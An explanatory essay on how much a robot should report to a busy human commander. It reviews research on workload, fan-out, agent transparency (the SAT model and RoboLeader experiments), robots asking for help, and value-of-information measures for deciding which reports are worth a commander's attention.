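# How much a robot should report to a busy human commander

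## The commander, the robot and the decision to report

A robot working under a human commander learns things the commander has not seen, such as a blocked stairwell, equipment that is no longer where it was, or a fault of its own. It can report each of them or stay silent. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) tell a short story in which a robot stays silent. Two human-robot pairs are on an urban search-and-rescue mission when word comes of a third area to search. Both humans are still busy, and each assumes the other will take it. The first robot expects to finish its share soon, so it decides to go and tells its partner, who agrees.

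Once there, the robot finds that it needs equipment the other pair is holding. It contacts the second robot, which predicts that its own team can spare the items for a while, gets its human's permission and drives to meet the first robot halfway. The first robot uses the equipment and returns it before the second searcher needs it. The first robot doesn't tell its own searcher about any of this, because it understands that the searcher has a high workload.

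This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and everything in it goes to plan. But it lays out the choice well, because the robot's silence rests on three judgements. The first is whether the fact matters to this particular person. The equipment belonged to the other pair and was returned in time, so the loan didn't affect anything the first searcher had to decide. (The second searcher did have a stake in it, and the second robot did ask.) The second judgement is whether the person can take the fact in now, and the robot decided that the first searcher couldn't. The third is whether the person already knows it.

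Earlier in the same story, the robot does decide to report. The first searcher finds a victim and needs a medical kit at once. The robot is carrying one but cannot deliver it because of other commitments, and it knows that the searcher does not know where to find one. So it leaves the kit in a hallway the searcher will pass through and reports that it is there. The searcher is busy at that moment, but the information is urgent and the searcher does not already have it.

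Any of these judgements can be wrong. If the first searcher had meanwhile decided to ask the other pair for the same equipment, the loan would have mattered a good deal. The robot could have predicted this only by keeping some record of what its partner believed and intended.

### What the commander is doing

Engineers call the general arrangement supervisory control. The human gives instructions from time to time and keeps receiving information from a machine that handles the moment-to-moment control. In one version, the machine runs continuously, and the human checks on it and intervenes when that seems necessary. In another, the machine carries out an instruction, reports the result and waits for the next one. In both versions, the commander (or operator) works largely from what the machine sends back. A report is any such message, whether a status update, an alert, an explanation or a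 request for help.

A robot can push a report by sending it unasked, or a commander can pull one by requesting it. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying where robot operators direct their attention, describes two working routines among people who monitor robots remotely. Some watch the camera feeds continuously, while others manage by exception, responding to alerts. Management by exception depends almost entirely on push, since an operator may never see what the robot does not flag. Continuous monitoring is closer to pull, but it clearly takes up the operator's attention.

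Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity their current tasks take up. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s, originally for paper and pencil. People rate a task on six scales, and NASA describes the overall score as a weighted average of the ratings. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for research on humans and robots, divides the scales into those about the demands of the task (mental demand, physical demand and time pressure) and those about how the person gets on with it (effort, frustration and performance).

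Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the questionnaire is retrospective, which makes it unsuitable for adjusting anything in real time. A researcher can use it to learn that the commander was swamped, but a robot can't use it to decide whether to interrupt in the next few seconds. Hunt and colleagues also note that too little workload can do harm, because people who have nothing to do may lose engagement and vigilance. A commander who hears nothing for a long time may not be ready to make the next decision.

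Reports are supposed to build situation awareness. The standard account, which goes back to the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality display for supervising a fleet of drones and tested pilots on each level. They put six experienced pilots in charge of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, and froze the simulation three times in each session to ask questions. To test perception, they asked how many drones were no longer working automatically; to test understanding, what had stopped each one; and to test foresight, how many more would probably stop within a minute.

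A commander can also suffer from information overload, which occurs when more information arrives than a person can attend to, process and fit together. Overload damages situation awareness, so a commander who receives many reports, each true and useful, can understand the situation less well than one who receives fewer. A similar pattern appears in pilots' answers to the questions Xu and colleagues asked about the mission as a whole, scored from 0 to 1. As the fleet grew from 5 to 15 drones, the pilots got better at naming the buildings where drones were working (from 0.65 to 0.80) but worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces (from 0.85 to 0.58). These results are consistent with overload but only suggestive, because there were just six pilots and their scores varied widely. The first question may also simply get easier when there are 15 drones and five buildings.

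A robot can therefore fail in two ways. It over-reports when the attention and delay its reports demand outweigh their benefit to the commander's decisions. It under-reports when it leaves out something that would have improved a decision. Chakraborti and colleagues regard working out when, what and how to communicate as a critical challenge for a robot teammate, because too much communication adds to the human's mental load and too little erodes the team's awareness of its situation. They also say that not every team member needs every piece of information.

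### Why more robots make it harder

A commander with one robot might cope with too many reports, or make up for too few by checking on the robot. Neither approach works for long with several robots, as simple arithmetic shows.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define neglect time as the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is the average time the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its best performance. Neglect time depends heavily on how the robot takes its orders. In a simulated maze study with 40 volunteers, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots that people steered by joystick or directed from junction to junction had dropped to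 zero or close to it.

The two quantities give a ceiling on the number of robots one person can manage, which the field calls fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each robot can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it. While the first robot runs unattended, the commander has time to serve three others, so one commander can handle four robots. With a fifth, some robot would go more than 60 seconds without attention on every round. The formula assumes identical robots whose jobs do not depend on one another, and a commander who does nothing else.

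By this arithmetic, reports help if they save the commander more time than they take. If reading and answering messages adds 10 seconds to each robot's turn, interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the ceiling falls from four robots to three. But Crandall and colleagues also note that a person returning to a robot after doing something else needs time to grasp its state, and performance may keep falling in the meantime. A good report could shorten that delay. If it cut the whole turn to 15 seconds, the ceiling would rise to five.

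Real commanders tend to fall short of the ceiling. Xu and colleagues chose their fleet sizes with an older version of the formula, from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which divides activity time by interaction time and adds nothing. Activity time here was the average interval between the interactions a drone required, about 263 seconds. Pilots had to launch drones after charging, plan new routes and fly them out of trouble, and the average interaction took 24.81 seconds. The formula therefore gives roughly 10.6 drones, so pilots should have had time to serve 10. But at 10 drones their awareness of what the drones were doing had already dropped from 0.86 to 0.63, and their workload on a ten-point scale had risen from 4.17 to 5.83. One licensed pilot called five drones comfortable and ten a stretch, and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

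In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that the shortfall arises because neglect time conflates how long the robot can manage alone with how long the human thinks it can. The wider the gap between the two, they argue, the further a person falls below the theoretical maximum. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. A commander who misjudges how long a robot can manage alone will presumably either check it too often or leave it idle. Reports therefore have another use, since they are one of the few things that could correct the commander's estimate.

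Hunt and colleagues stress, though, that there is no universal number; the limit depends on the task, the interface and how the robots behave. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on a field exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in November 2021. Their algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates. The commander gave orders mostly to groups, and the robots planned their own routes and swapped places when batteries ran low. The interface played a sound for important events, such as the discovery of a hazard, and a synthetic voice announced failed manoeuvres. The commander could also hide whole classes of objects from view. This evidence suggests that a commander's workload depends less on the number of robots than on the number of things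 that call for attention.

### What there is to report

The robot may have noticed a change in the surroundings, such as the blocked stairwell. It can be hard for the robot to judge whether the change is relevant, because it often doesn't know what decision depends on it. The commander, whose map is now out of date, has no reason to ask. Some changes need no report because the robot can deal with them itself. In the story by Chakraborti and colleagues, the first robot finds a heavy object across the entrance to a hallway, infers from what it knows of its partner's strength and goal that it should help, and moves the object out of the way.

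A report may instead concern the robot's own state or its mistakes. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes an early experiment in which sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems at the side of the screen. Sometimes they steered the robot directly, and sometimes they set waypoints and let it drive. The robot occasionally got stuck. When no alert sounded, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with the stoppage if they had left the driving to the robot than when they steered it themselves. An alarm with a flashing icon removed the difference. The study was small and the task simple, but it is plausible that the better a robot does alone, the more its commander turns to other work and relies on the robot to announce that it has stopped. The paper adds the familiar warning that false alarms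 can make people discount real ones.

A request for help differs from both because it requires the commander to act, and the robot may stand idle until they do. Many robots ask by fixed rule. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used one such rule as a baseline for robots exploring tunnel-like spaces. It raised an alert if the robot had moved less than four centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or if the explored area had not grown in 10. The rule does not depend on whether the human's help is likely to do any good. Jiang and colleagues trained a replacement that does, and their scoring of unanswered alerts amounts to a working definition of over-reporting. They counted an unanswered alert as justified if the robot stayed stuck and unnecessary if it got going again by itself.

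A robot's request for help can be justified and still come at a bad time. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) simulates robots that share transport work with hospital staff. A dispatch rule designed to minimise lateness sends the robots out when the queue is long, which is when all the staff are occupied, so most calls for help reach people who are already busy. A simple rule based on staff availability halved both the number of calls and the time robots spent waiting for people. Because the staff were simulated, these results don't show how much the calls would annoy real people. The paper says that field trials should measure interruption and perceived workload, and suggests that real staff should be able to postpone or decline a call.

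### Three positions

People take roughly three positions on how much the robot should report, and each treats the borrowed equipment differently. The first is to keep the commander fully informed. On this view the robot should have told the first searcher about the loan, because it may guess wrongly about what matters to the person who has to decide. The second is to report only what would change a decision, weighing how much a report would improve the commander's choice against how much attention it would take. The loan then goes unmentioned, as it did in the story. One of the pilots who tried the drone display of Xu and colleagues similarly asked that the system report only the complex errors. The third is to let the commander set the terms. The searcher would have told the robot beforehand whether borrowed equipment was worth an interruption, and could have asked for an account of it at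 any time.

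## The case for keeping the commander fully informed

People who favour generous reporting object to letting the robot choose what to report, because a person who hears only what a machine selects will gradually lose the ability to command it. They can hold this view without thinking that the loan of equipment was important.

### Why holding back is risky

The best-known worry is the out-of-the-loop problem. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator moves from doing the work to watching it and has fewer chances to learn how the system behaves. Skills fade and attention drifts. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over a situation they have not been following. Researchers have traced accidents as different as Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 at least partly to this problem. In the maze experiment of Goodrich and colleagues, people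 who had left the driving to the robot were slower to notice that it was stuck, which is a mild form of the same problem.

Wright (2016) argues in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* that an operator who can see neither the surroundings nor the machine's reasoning has no incentive to take part in the decision. The operator's isolation can then be mistaken for complacency.

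Generous reporting also guards against the robot misjudging what is relevant. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, interviewed five specialists from universities, robotics companies and a space agency. The specialists pointed out that information meant only for background awareness can become urgent when the context changes. On this view, reporting too much is a less serious mistake than reporting too little, because a commander can skip an irrelevant report but cannot act on one the robot never sent.

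The remaining argument is that full information helps a commander develop calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the robot's actual reliability, whether high or low. Experience alone builds this trust slowly and crudely. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites earlier findings that operators need about 20 interactions to match their trust to a robot's reliability, and that trust tends to jump when reliability reaches roughly 70–80% instead of rising steadily. From the robot's record alone, a commander can only judge the robot overall, but a commander who can also see its reasons can reject a single bad recommendation from a robot that is usually right.

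### What a full report contains

The standard account of what such a robot should report is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues published in 2014. They define an interface as transparent if it helps an operator understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model specifies what information would support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

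Suppose a search robot finds the west stairwell blocked. At level 1 it reports what is happening and what it is trying to do: "West stairwell blocked. Going to the second floor by the east stairs." The commander can now correct the map and knows where the robot is heading.

At level 2 the robot adds its reasoning: "Chose the east stairs over the ramp because the ramp is longer and the battery is at 40%." This lets the commander correct the robot's premises. A commander who knows of a charging point at the top of the ramp can overrule the choice, even though the robot has no record of it.

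At level 3, the robot adds what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain it is: "Arriving in six minutes with 25% battery. One chance in five that the east stairs are blocked too." The commander can then decide whether to send a second robot now or wait to see whether the first gets through.

Experimenters usually make the levels cumulative, so people who see the forecast also see the reasoning and the current state. Each added level makes the report longer, and even designers who like the model use its upper levels sparingly. *Designing Intent* (2025), a framework for robots in industrial workspaces, recommends prioritizing level 1 when the work is moving fast and adding level 3 only when the person has attention to spare.

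### The RoboLeader experiments

Wright, who helped write the SAT model, tested part of it on people who were busy with other tasks. In the first experiment, 60 volunteers each supervised a convoy of three vehicles (their own, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone) through a simulated town on three missions of about half an hour each. A software agent called RoboLeader managed the route and recommended six detours per mission, four of them right and two wrong. The participant accepted or rejected each one.

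Participants could catch RoboLeader's mistakes because headquarters sent them updates that RoboLeader did not have. But a message from one source or the other arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants also had to watch the camera feeds for threats and answer questions from headquarters.

Wright divided the volunteers into three groups of 20, which differed only in what RoboLeader showed them. One group saw only a notice that RoboLeader recommended a change of path. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog or sniper fire. The last group saw the reason and how many hours old the information behind it was. Wright counted each time a volunteer accepted a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency.

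The second experiment used 60 new volunteers. In the first, the map had shown one hazard at each decision and nothing about the alternative route. In the second, it showed several hazards across both routes. RoboLeader's explanations were correspondingly longer, listing every hazard and marking its weight as high, medium or low.

| Average per participant | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
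|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: correct decisions (out of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Experiment 1: workload (NASA-TLX) | 64.70 | 65.18 | 60.70 |
| Experiment 2: wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: correct decisions (out of 18) | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |
| Experiment 2: workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.03 | 62.80 | 61.48 |

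In the first experiment, people who got no reasons accepted just over half of the wrong recommendations, about the same as chance. A short explanation cut that share by almost two thirds without slowing decisions, and people who got one raised fewer false alarms when looking for threats. This is good evidence that people who can't see a machine's reasoning stop checking it.

Wright expected workload to rise with each addition, but it didn't in either experiment. Participants rated only the route task and their dealings with RoboLeader, so the questionnaire could have missed extra workload elsewhere. In the second experiment, though, eye tracking showed that people who received reasons had smaller pupils, a sign of lower mental effort.

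In the first experiment, participants who saw only the reason made the fewest mistakes but gave RoboLeader the lowest marks for trust and usability, about 95 out of 140, against 104 and 107 in the other groups. These low marks don't necessarily weaken the case for informing the commander. Seeing the reasoning seems to have made participants more critical of an agent that was wrong a third of the time, which is how calibrated trust should work. A designer who relied on these ratings alone would have chosen a version that led to more mistakes.

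Adding the age of the information then undid most of the benefit, as wrong acceptances more than doubled from 1.14 to 2.65. Wright's explanation is that nobody had told participants how to weigh the figure, and its ambiguity encouraged them to defer to the agent. The transcripts suggest that the figure could hardly have helped them anyway, since it was the same in 15 of the 18 messages. It was also a poor stand-in for level 3 of the SAT model, because it contained no forecast. So the result is a reason to be wary of adding plausible details that people can't use, but it doesn't show whether a good forecast would have helped.

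In the second experiment, wrong acceptances were low in all three groups and did not differ significantly between them. RoboLeader's reasons added little once participants could see the hazards for themselves. But the fuller map also made people more sceptical of RoboLeader's advice, whether it was good or bad. On average they rejected more than three of the 12 good recommendations, compared with fewer than one in the first experiment, and each decision took three to five seconds longer. Overall scores were no better than in the first experiment, and they were clearly worse in the group that saw only the reasons.

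### Asking for help the robot does not need

A question is harder for a commander to ignore than a report. In *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023) suspect that status updates and explanations often produce only level 1 awareness, in which the person registers a fact without thinking about what it means. They propose that a robot should sometimes ask for advice it does not need, to make the person think about the robot's situation. They call this performative autonomy because the robot acts as if it has less autonomy than it does.

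In a test of the idea, 263 crowdworkers watched a free-flying robot move cargo around a simulated International Space Station for eight minutes. Every 80 seconds the robot found a cargo berth blocked. With some participants, it took the best corrective action without saying anything. With others, it proposed that action and asked for a yes or no. With the rest, it asked an open question about which option to take.

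Participants also had a number task to keep them busy. In the easy version they repeated the number on the screen, and in the hardest they recalled the number from two steps earlier. Every 100 seconds the screen went blank and they had to say which of three berths was blocked.

When the robot stayed silent, people answered awareness questions correctly 44% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. That rose to 60% when the robot asked them a handful of yes-or-no questions and 62% when it asked open ones. People's ratings of their own workload rose with the difficulty of the number task, but the robot's questions had no detectable effect on them.

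This robot always knew the right answer. In a second experiment, with 318 people, Roy and colleagues made it unreliable. It sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked, and it chose badly in at least three of its five placements without realising it. One might expect questions to help even more here, since people now had errors to catch. The results were much patchier:

| Berth questions answered correctly | Silent robot | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
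|---|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| High workload | 38% | 38% | 57% |

The three did not clearly differ at medium workload. So the open question helped only the busiest people, who were presumably the ones losing track. The yes-or-no question never helped, and when people had little else to do, it left them no better than guessing. People also answered it less accurately than the open question (54% against 78%) and took almost twice as long (15.9 seconds against 8.7).

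Roy and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question saves the person no thought, because they still have to work out the best option, compare it with the robot's and, if the two differ, reject the proposal and choose again. People may also have picked up the robot's mistake from the question, though the experiment can't show this.

The first experiment gives some support to the out-of-the-loop argument. When the robot did everything itself, and did it correctly, its supervisor knew very little. But Roy and colleagues compared a robot that asked questions with a silent one, and did not include one that stated what it was doing, so it remains unclear whether asking works better than telling. They also did not vary how often the robot asked. This could matter because a commander who discovers that many requests are for show may start to take the real ones less seriously, as people do with false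 alarms.

### Notices that designers treat as compulsory

Engineers who write requirements for safety-critical robots already make some reports mandatory. Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the international standards body ISO, and sorted them into 21 types. Such documents normally use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations.

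Mode changes are a clear case for keeping the commander informed. A NASA standard states that a robot "shall notify the human operator of mode changes of any safety-critical operations". This is meant to prevent what Wright describes as mode confusion, in which an operator mistakes the machine's mode and responds in ways that don't suit the actual one. Ten of the 361 requirements concern such notices.

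Another 35 concern the robot's status. NASA's version covers the robot's current state, its projected future state, any failure or decline in performance, and how uncertain the projection is. The standard's example is battery power compared with the distance left to travel. This in effect makes levels 1 and 3 of the SAT model a rule.

Level 2 appears in the rules for decision aids, which must explain their recommendations, explain the consequences of possible actions, and notify the operator when a problem is beyond their capability. The notification looks important for a commander who relies on the machine's advice, yet only three of the 361 requirements call for it. Mavridou and colleagues found no such requirement in the separate collection of 448 that they used to check their scheme.

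Some rules also govern how the report reaches the person. US aviation regulations require warnings to attract attention through at least two senses, for instance with a sound and a light. NASA requires a robot that crosses its safety threshold either to protect itself, for example by stopping, or to ask the operator to take control safely.

This supports generous reporting up to a point. The rules require a robot to report some things however busy the operator is, but not everything it knows. NASA requires the system to record general operational and performance data and make them available, which leaves the operator to look up what they want. None of these rules would have required the rescue robot to mention the loan.

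The documents specify in detail what a robot must send, but they contain little about checking whether anyone has taken it in. Only nine of the 361 requirements in the first collection, and 15 of the 448 in the second, deal with the robot monitoring its human teammate.

### Shown but not understood

This gap leads to the main objection to keeping the commander fully informed: showing people more does not ensure that they understand more. Wright's two experiments provide direct evidence. Shortly after each route decision, headquarters asked participants why they were on their current route. People who had just read RoboLeader's reasons did not answer significantly better in either experiment than people who had seen only a recommendation.

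In the first experiment, the people who received the most information scored highest on noticing what was around the convoy. Wright doubts that this was a real gain, because they also accepted more bad advice, and suspects that they neglected the route task to watch the surroundings. The FAA's design standard recommends bringing in adaptive automation, which adjusts how much the machine does by itself, when the user ignores a critical amount of information.

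More recent experiments are inconclusive. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) tested a display that gave operators a high-level evaluation of the robot's surroundings during a mock disaster-response mission, so they didn't have to work it out themselves. The display lowered perceived workload and helped operators switch faster between levels of autonomy when needed. Participants who trusted the system more also chose to drive the robot manually more often, which suggests that the extra information drew them back into controlling it.

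People who accept or reject automated advice about uninhabited vehicles have likewise been faster and more accurate when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these operators should choose for themselves how much of it they see.

Other results point the opposite way. Amanda Bond, a human-factors researcher, compared low, medium and high transparency and found no change in performance or situation awareness, but participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased. In at least one other multitasking trial, transparent displays raised workload and made people worse at monitoring the system. Results may differ because some displays spare people some reasoning while others give them more to think about, but these studies vary in too many ways to be sure.

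Defenders of generous reporting can fairly reply that silence doesn't produce understanding either, and that in Wright's first experiment the people told least did worst. If a report confuses people, the designer should rewrite it. The age of the information might have helped if someone had explained how to use it. A commander can also make a better decision without being able to pass a test on it afterwards, as the people who received RoboLeader's reasons did.

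But this reply supports something narrower than full information. The messages that helped most in Wright's experiments were a few lines long, arrived when a decision was due, and gave a reason that the participant could check against news from headquarters. The questions in Roy and colleagues' study also came when there was a choice to make. Neither study tested a robot that reports everything it notices. Both support giving a commander reasons when a decision is due much more strongly than they support telling a busy searcher about equipment that has already gone back.

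## The case for reporting only what would change a decision

If reports help most when a decision is due, a robot could estimate how much each report would help and compare that with the time it would take to read. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked out how to do this for the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from NASA's Mission Control Center.

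When something went wrong during an engine burn, these engineers had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too soon could leave the Shuttle short of the speed it needed and force it to ditch in the ocean. The main screen showed the state of every engine at once, and other screens showed data on trends. A person needs time to take in each reading, even though a computer can display it with very little computation.

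Horvitz and Barry belonged to the Vista project, which built software to help engineers deal with faults. Vista-II, which went into service in 1993, ranked possible faults by probability and possible actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. The early Vista systems also enlarged the panel for a subsystem in trouble, and engineers could still call up any other data by hand. The measure described below came later, and in 1995 it was running only in a prototype of Vista-III, which used it to colour the most important readings. Horvitz and Barry say that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but they give no measurements of whether it improved anyone's decisions.

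### What a report is worth

The measure is the expected value of revealed information (EVRI): how much better the commander's best decision becomes once the commander sees a fact that the machine already holds. Suppose a commander has to send a rescue team by one of two routes. Route A is worth 100 points if it is clear and 20 if it is blocked and the team has to turn back. Route B is slow but reliable, and worth 80. The commander thinks A is 90% likely to be clear. A robot has just found evidence that makes A 70% likely to be blocked. The calculation has three steps:

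1. Find the best choice on what the commander has seen. A is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, against 80 for B, so the commander picks A.
2. Find the best choice on all the evidence. A is now worth only 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, so the best choice is B.
3. Score both choices on all the evidence. B is worth 80 and A is worth 44, so EVRI = 80 − 44 = 36.

The third step makes the measure work for bad news. After the report, the commander expects 80 points instead of 92, so the report can look harmful. But the 92 was based on a mistake, and the original route was really worth 44. *Where Do You Mean?* (Jian, 2026), a design for robot teams that talk in ordinary language, also defines a relevant message as one that improves the recipient's predicted decision. However, its formula subtracts the value the recipient expected before the message from the value expected after it. Applied literally to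 the two routes, that gives 80 − 92 = −12, so the robot would not report the blockage. This may only be a slip in the notation, as Jian's design is still in progress and has no full results yet.

EVRI is zero whenever a report leaves the choice unchanged. In the example, the two routes are equally good when A is 75% likely to be clear. A report that lowers the chance from 90% to 80% is true and new, but its EVRI for this decision is zero because A is still the better route. The equipment loan in the search-and-rescue story also scores zero, because the first searcher would have done the same either way.

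EVRI applies when the robot already has a result and only has to decide whether to report it. The ordinary value of information instead applies before a test is run, so it averages over the possible results.

### What it costs to read

Horvitz and Barry then make the value of each outcome depend on when the person acts. Reading a report takes time, so the net EVRI is the value of acting later with the report minus the value of acting sooner without it. If the delay lowers the value of the outcome by 5 points whichever route the team takes, the net value is 36 − 5 = 31 and the robot should report.

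A single subtraction is enough here only because the delay is equally harmful on both routes. In general, delay can change which action is best. Horvitz and Barry asked an expert how the chance of destroying a Shuttle engine rose as a burn continued during a propellant failure. If an extra minute of reading makes an explosion much more likely, an engineer may do better to stop the burn at once than to keep reading to find out whether stopping is necessary.

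Now suppose the commander is treating a casualty and an interruption would cost 40 points. The net value is −4, so the robot waits. How a robot might measure that cost is a separate problem. Waiting makes sense only if the robot repeats the calculation. If the commander finishes with the casualty before the team sets out, the cost may drop back to 5, making the report worth sending. Once the team is halfway along route A, the report may be worth much less because turning back would take longer.

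### Whether the commander will use it

EVRI assumes that the commander chooses as well as the evidence allows. Horvitz and Barry's more general measure, the expected value of displayed information, drops this assumption. It uses the probability that the commander would make each possible choice with the report and without it, and scores the choices on all the evidence as before.

Suppose the commander would certainly take route A without the report, and would switch to B with probability 0.75 after reading it. The expected result is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 44 = 71 with the report, compared with 44 without it. The report is therefore worth 27, or 22 after subtracting 5 for the burden of reading it. Given that burden, the robot should report as long as the chance of a switch exceeds about 14%, so reporting can be worthwhile even when the commander is fairly stubborn.

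This measure can be negative even when reading takes no time or effort, because a person may misread a true report and change to a worse choice. Something like this happened in Wright's first experiment, where people who also saw the age of the information accepted more bad advice. EVRI can be negative too, but only if the robot reveals part of its evidence and that part is misleading.

The measure can also allow for what the commander already knows. Let q be the chance that the commander has heard about the blockage from someone else. A commander who knows will take route B anyway and gains nothing from the report, but still has to read it. The robot should therefore report only if

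(1 − q) × 36 > 5

which holds when q is below about 86%. If the robot thinks it even odds that the commander knows, the report is worth 18 and should go out. At 90% it is worth 3.6, less than the cost of reading it. The threshold is high because the stakes are large compared with the reading cost. If that cost rose to 20, the robot should keep quiet once q passed about 44%. A robot that uses this rule needs some way to estimate q.

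The fuller measure takes more work than EVRI. The Vista team had expert trainers build models of what trainees believed, usually by starting with the expert model and deleting distinctions a trainee would not make. Horvitz and Barry preferred EVRI for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, and thought the fuller measure was more promising for training.

### Why surprising facts are not always useful

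A simpler policy would be to report whatever would surprise the commander most, which doesn't require the robot to know what the commander is deciding. Information theory measures surprise in bits, and the answer to a fifty-fifty question carries one bit.

The most uncertain question may be trivial. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that choosing by information gained can be arbitrarily worse than choosing by effect on the decision. The proof is about which calculation a computer should run next, but the same reasoning applies to reports. Suppose one question is a coin toss where a wrong answer loses 1 point, and in another the less likely answer has a 10% chance of being right and a mistake loses 100 points. Settling the first gives one bit and saves half a point on average, while settling the second gives about 0.47 bits and saves 10 points on average. A robot that ranked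 facts by information would report the first, which is worth a twentieth as much.

A confidence threshold has a similar weakness, because it ignores the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model assistants that can either ask the user a question or get on with the task. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than, for example, 90% sure treats the two alike, although a wrong diagnosis loses ten times as many points. The paper's method subtracts a penalty for each question from the question's expected benefit. Across this test, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the assistants were asking questions rather than sending reports, and the researchers chose the size of the penalty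 themselves.

Informativeness may still be the right measure for helping a commander with decisions outside the robot's model, which EVRI does not cover. The planner in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) chooses whichever part of a robot's plan best distinguishes it from the other plans a person might expect. This was usually something near the end. In a user study, the planner announced the robot's exit point and the objects it would gather first, and participants found its messages informative. A commander who knows where a robot will end up can infer much of what it will do before then, which could help with those decisions.

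### Facts that matter only together

The main technical flaw appears when the robot judges its facts one at a time. Suppose that instead of the single strong piece of evidence above, it has found two signs of damage on route A, such as a cracked wall and a sagging ceiling. If the signs are independent and each divides the odds that A is clear by 2.5, together they divide the odds by 6.25.

| What the commander sees | Odds that A is clear | Chance that A is clear | Apparent value of A | Choice | EVRI |
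|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 9 to 1 | 90% | 92 | A | – |
| One sign | 3.6 to 1 | 78% | 82.6 | A | 0 |
| Both signs | 1.44 to 1 | 59% | 67.2 | B | 12.8 |

Neither sign alone would change the commander's choice, so a robot that evaluates them one at a time gives each a value of zero and reports neither. The commander then takes route A, which is really worth 67.2, instead of route B, which is worth 80. Sending both reports would have gained 12.8, or 2.8 if we subtract 5 for the effort of reading each one.

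Before Horvitz and Barry wrote, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) had discussed this for expert systems that recommend medical tests. The paper calls an analysis myopic if it values each test as though the doctor will act immediately afterwards, and notes that a pair of tests can be worth its cost even when no single test is.

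Their remedy ranks the items by net value, then tests the best item, the best two, the best three, and so on. If any of these sets has a positive net value, the system recommends the first item and starts again. For the two signs of damage, the first sign alone scores −5 and the pair scores 2.8, so the robot sends the first sign. The second is then worth 12.8 by itself, so the robot sends it too. With ten items, the method checks ten sets instead of 1,023, but it can miss a good combination if the ranking does not place its items together.

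No quick method is likely to find the best set of items to report every time. Krause and Guestrin (2009) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that finding it is intractable in general. Many useful quantities have diminishing returns, where each new item adds less than the one before. For these, picking the best item at each step always achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Krause and Guestrin also prove that the value of information lacks this property, because a person may need several observations before changing course.

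Judging each fact separately also leads robots to report too much when facts overlap. If two robots find the same blocked stairwell, each may calculate that its report is worth 36, and the commander reads both even though the second adds nothing. A robot can avoid this if it learns what the others have already sent.

Horvitz and Barry describe another shortcut for highlighting data already on a screen, which scores each item by how much worse the decision would be if the operator could not see it. This would highlight both signs in the pair above, because hiding either one would send the team down route A. But if there were a third sign of the same strength, any two would be enough to change the choice, so each of the three would score zero and none would be highlighted.

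A more promising option, which Horvitz and Barry also suggest, is to search for the smallest set of facts that leads to the same choice as all the evidence. In the example, that set is the two signs together. The robot could send them as one report: "Cracked wall and sagging ceiling on route A. About 59% likely to be clear." This may take less time to read than two messages, and it gives the commander the reasons as well as the conclusion.

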